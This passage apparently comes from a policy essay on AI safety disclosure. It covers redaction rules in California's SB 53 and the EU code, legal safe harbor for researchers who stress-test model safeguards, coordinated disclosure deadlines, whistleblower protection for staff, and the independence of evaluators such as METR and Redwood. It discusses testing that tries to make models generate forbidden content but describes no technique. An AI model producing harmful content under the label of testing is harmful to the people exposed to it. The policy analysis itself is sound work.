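None of the three includes embarrassment as a ground, but "trade secrets" and "sensitive commercial information" are flexible terms, and a company can often argue that a test result falls under one of them. California's duty to explain is valuable because a company that writes "trade secret" over a paragraph about a model's failures invites questions that a silent deletion wouldn't. The five-year rule also helps, since an investigator could later compare the redaction with the text beneath it.

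California requires a company to publish its reasons for redactions, but nobody outside the company routinely reads what it removed. In the EU, officials can read more of the original, but the public may get only a summary with unexplained gaps. A stronger system would require a public reason for each redaction and have an official check that the reason is true.

These rules apply only to documents that a developer has to produce. They wouldn't have required NIST to publish its study, and they don't give the researcher a right to publish a paper her manager wants to withhold. They also cover little of the withholding by universities and non-profits, where most of the norms that Millidge criticised developed.

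### Protection for people who disclose

The researcher may also stay silent because she fears retaliation. If she publishes a weakness in a company's model, the company could sue her or close her account, which it almost certainly won't do if she says nothing. Suppose she estimates a 2% chance of a lawsuit that would cost her $500,000. Publishing then has an expected cost to her of $10,000, and the paper may earn her nothing even if it is worth millions to the public.

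ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* describes an earlier open letter about this problem. Companies reasonably forbid users to generate harmful content, but testing a safeguard often requires trying to generate it. The signatories said that auditors feared bans and legal action for doing so. They asked for a "safe harbor" for responsible testing and direct channels for reporting the results. Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance complained that the only way to have an impact was to expose a company's failures publicly. Without protection, researchers may disclose fewer flaws, and may do so less carefully, since those who can't report a flaw privately may post it publicly instead.

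Such a rule needs conditions, because otherwise it would also protect someone who posts a working attack and calls it research. Under the EU code, signatories promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who meet conditions that include not deliberately misusing private user data, not endangering public safety, not using their findings as a threat, and following the company's procedure for reporting weaknesses. That procedure can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases such as when publication would materially increase a systemic risk. The company has to justify any longer delay by the danger of the finding. This is coordinated disclosure with a much shorter deadline than Project Zero's 90 days.

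Employees need a different kind of protection. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against staff who work on serious risks and report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It's unclear whether the law would protect staff who reported the danger to an outside evaluator, who might understand it better.

Some of the workshop participants addressed a harder case when they wanted legal protection for people who disclose a risk before a remedy exists. A developer that announces a danger it can't yet fix gives evidence to anyone who later sues it, so its lawyers may prefer that it never investigate. The law could bar claimants from using the announcement itself as proof of negligence. But it shouldn't excuse the developer from paying for harm it could have prevented, because then a company could report a danger, leave it in place and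 face no consequences.

None of these protections would have removed the pressure on METR and Redwood. When they drafted the Hugging Face report, they were afraid of making companies less willing to let anyone in next time, not of a lawsuit. As long as developers choose their own evaluators, an evaluator who writes a harsh report risks not being invited back. Lawmakers could change that by requiring developers to admit evaluators selected by a regulator or some other independent body.
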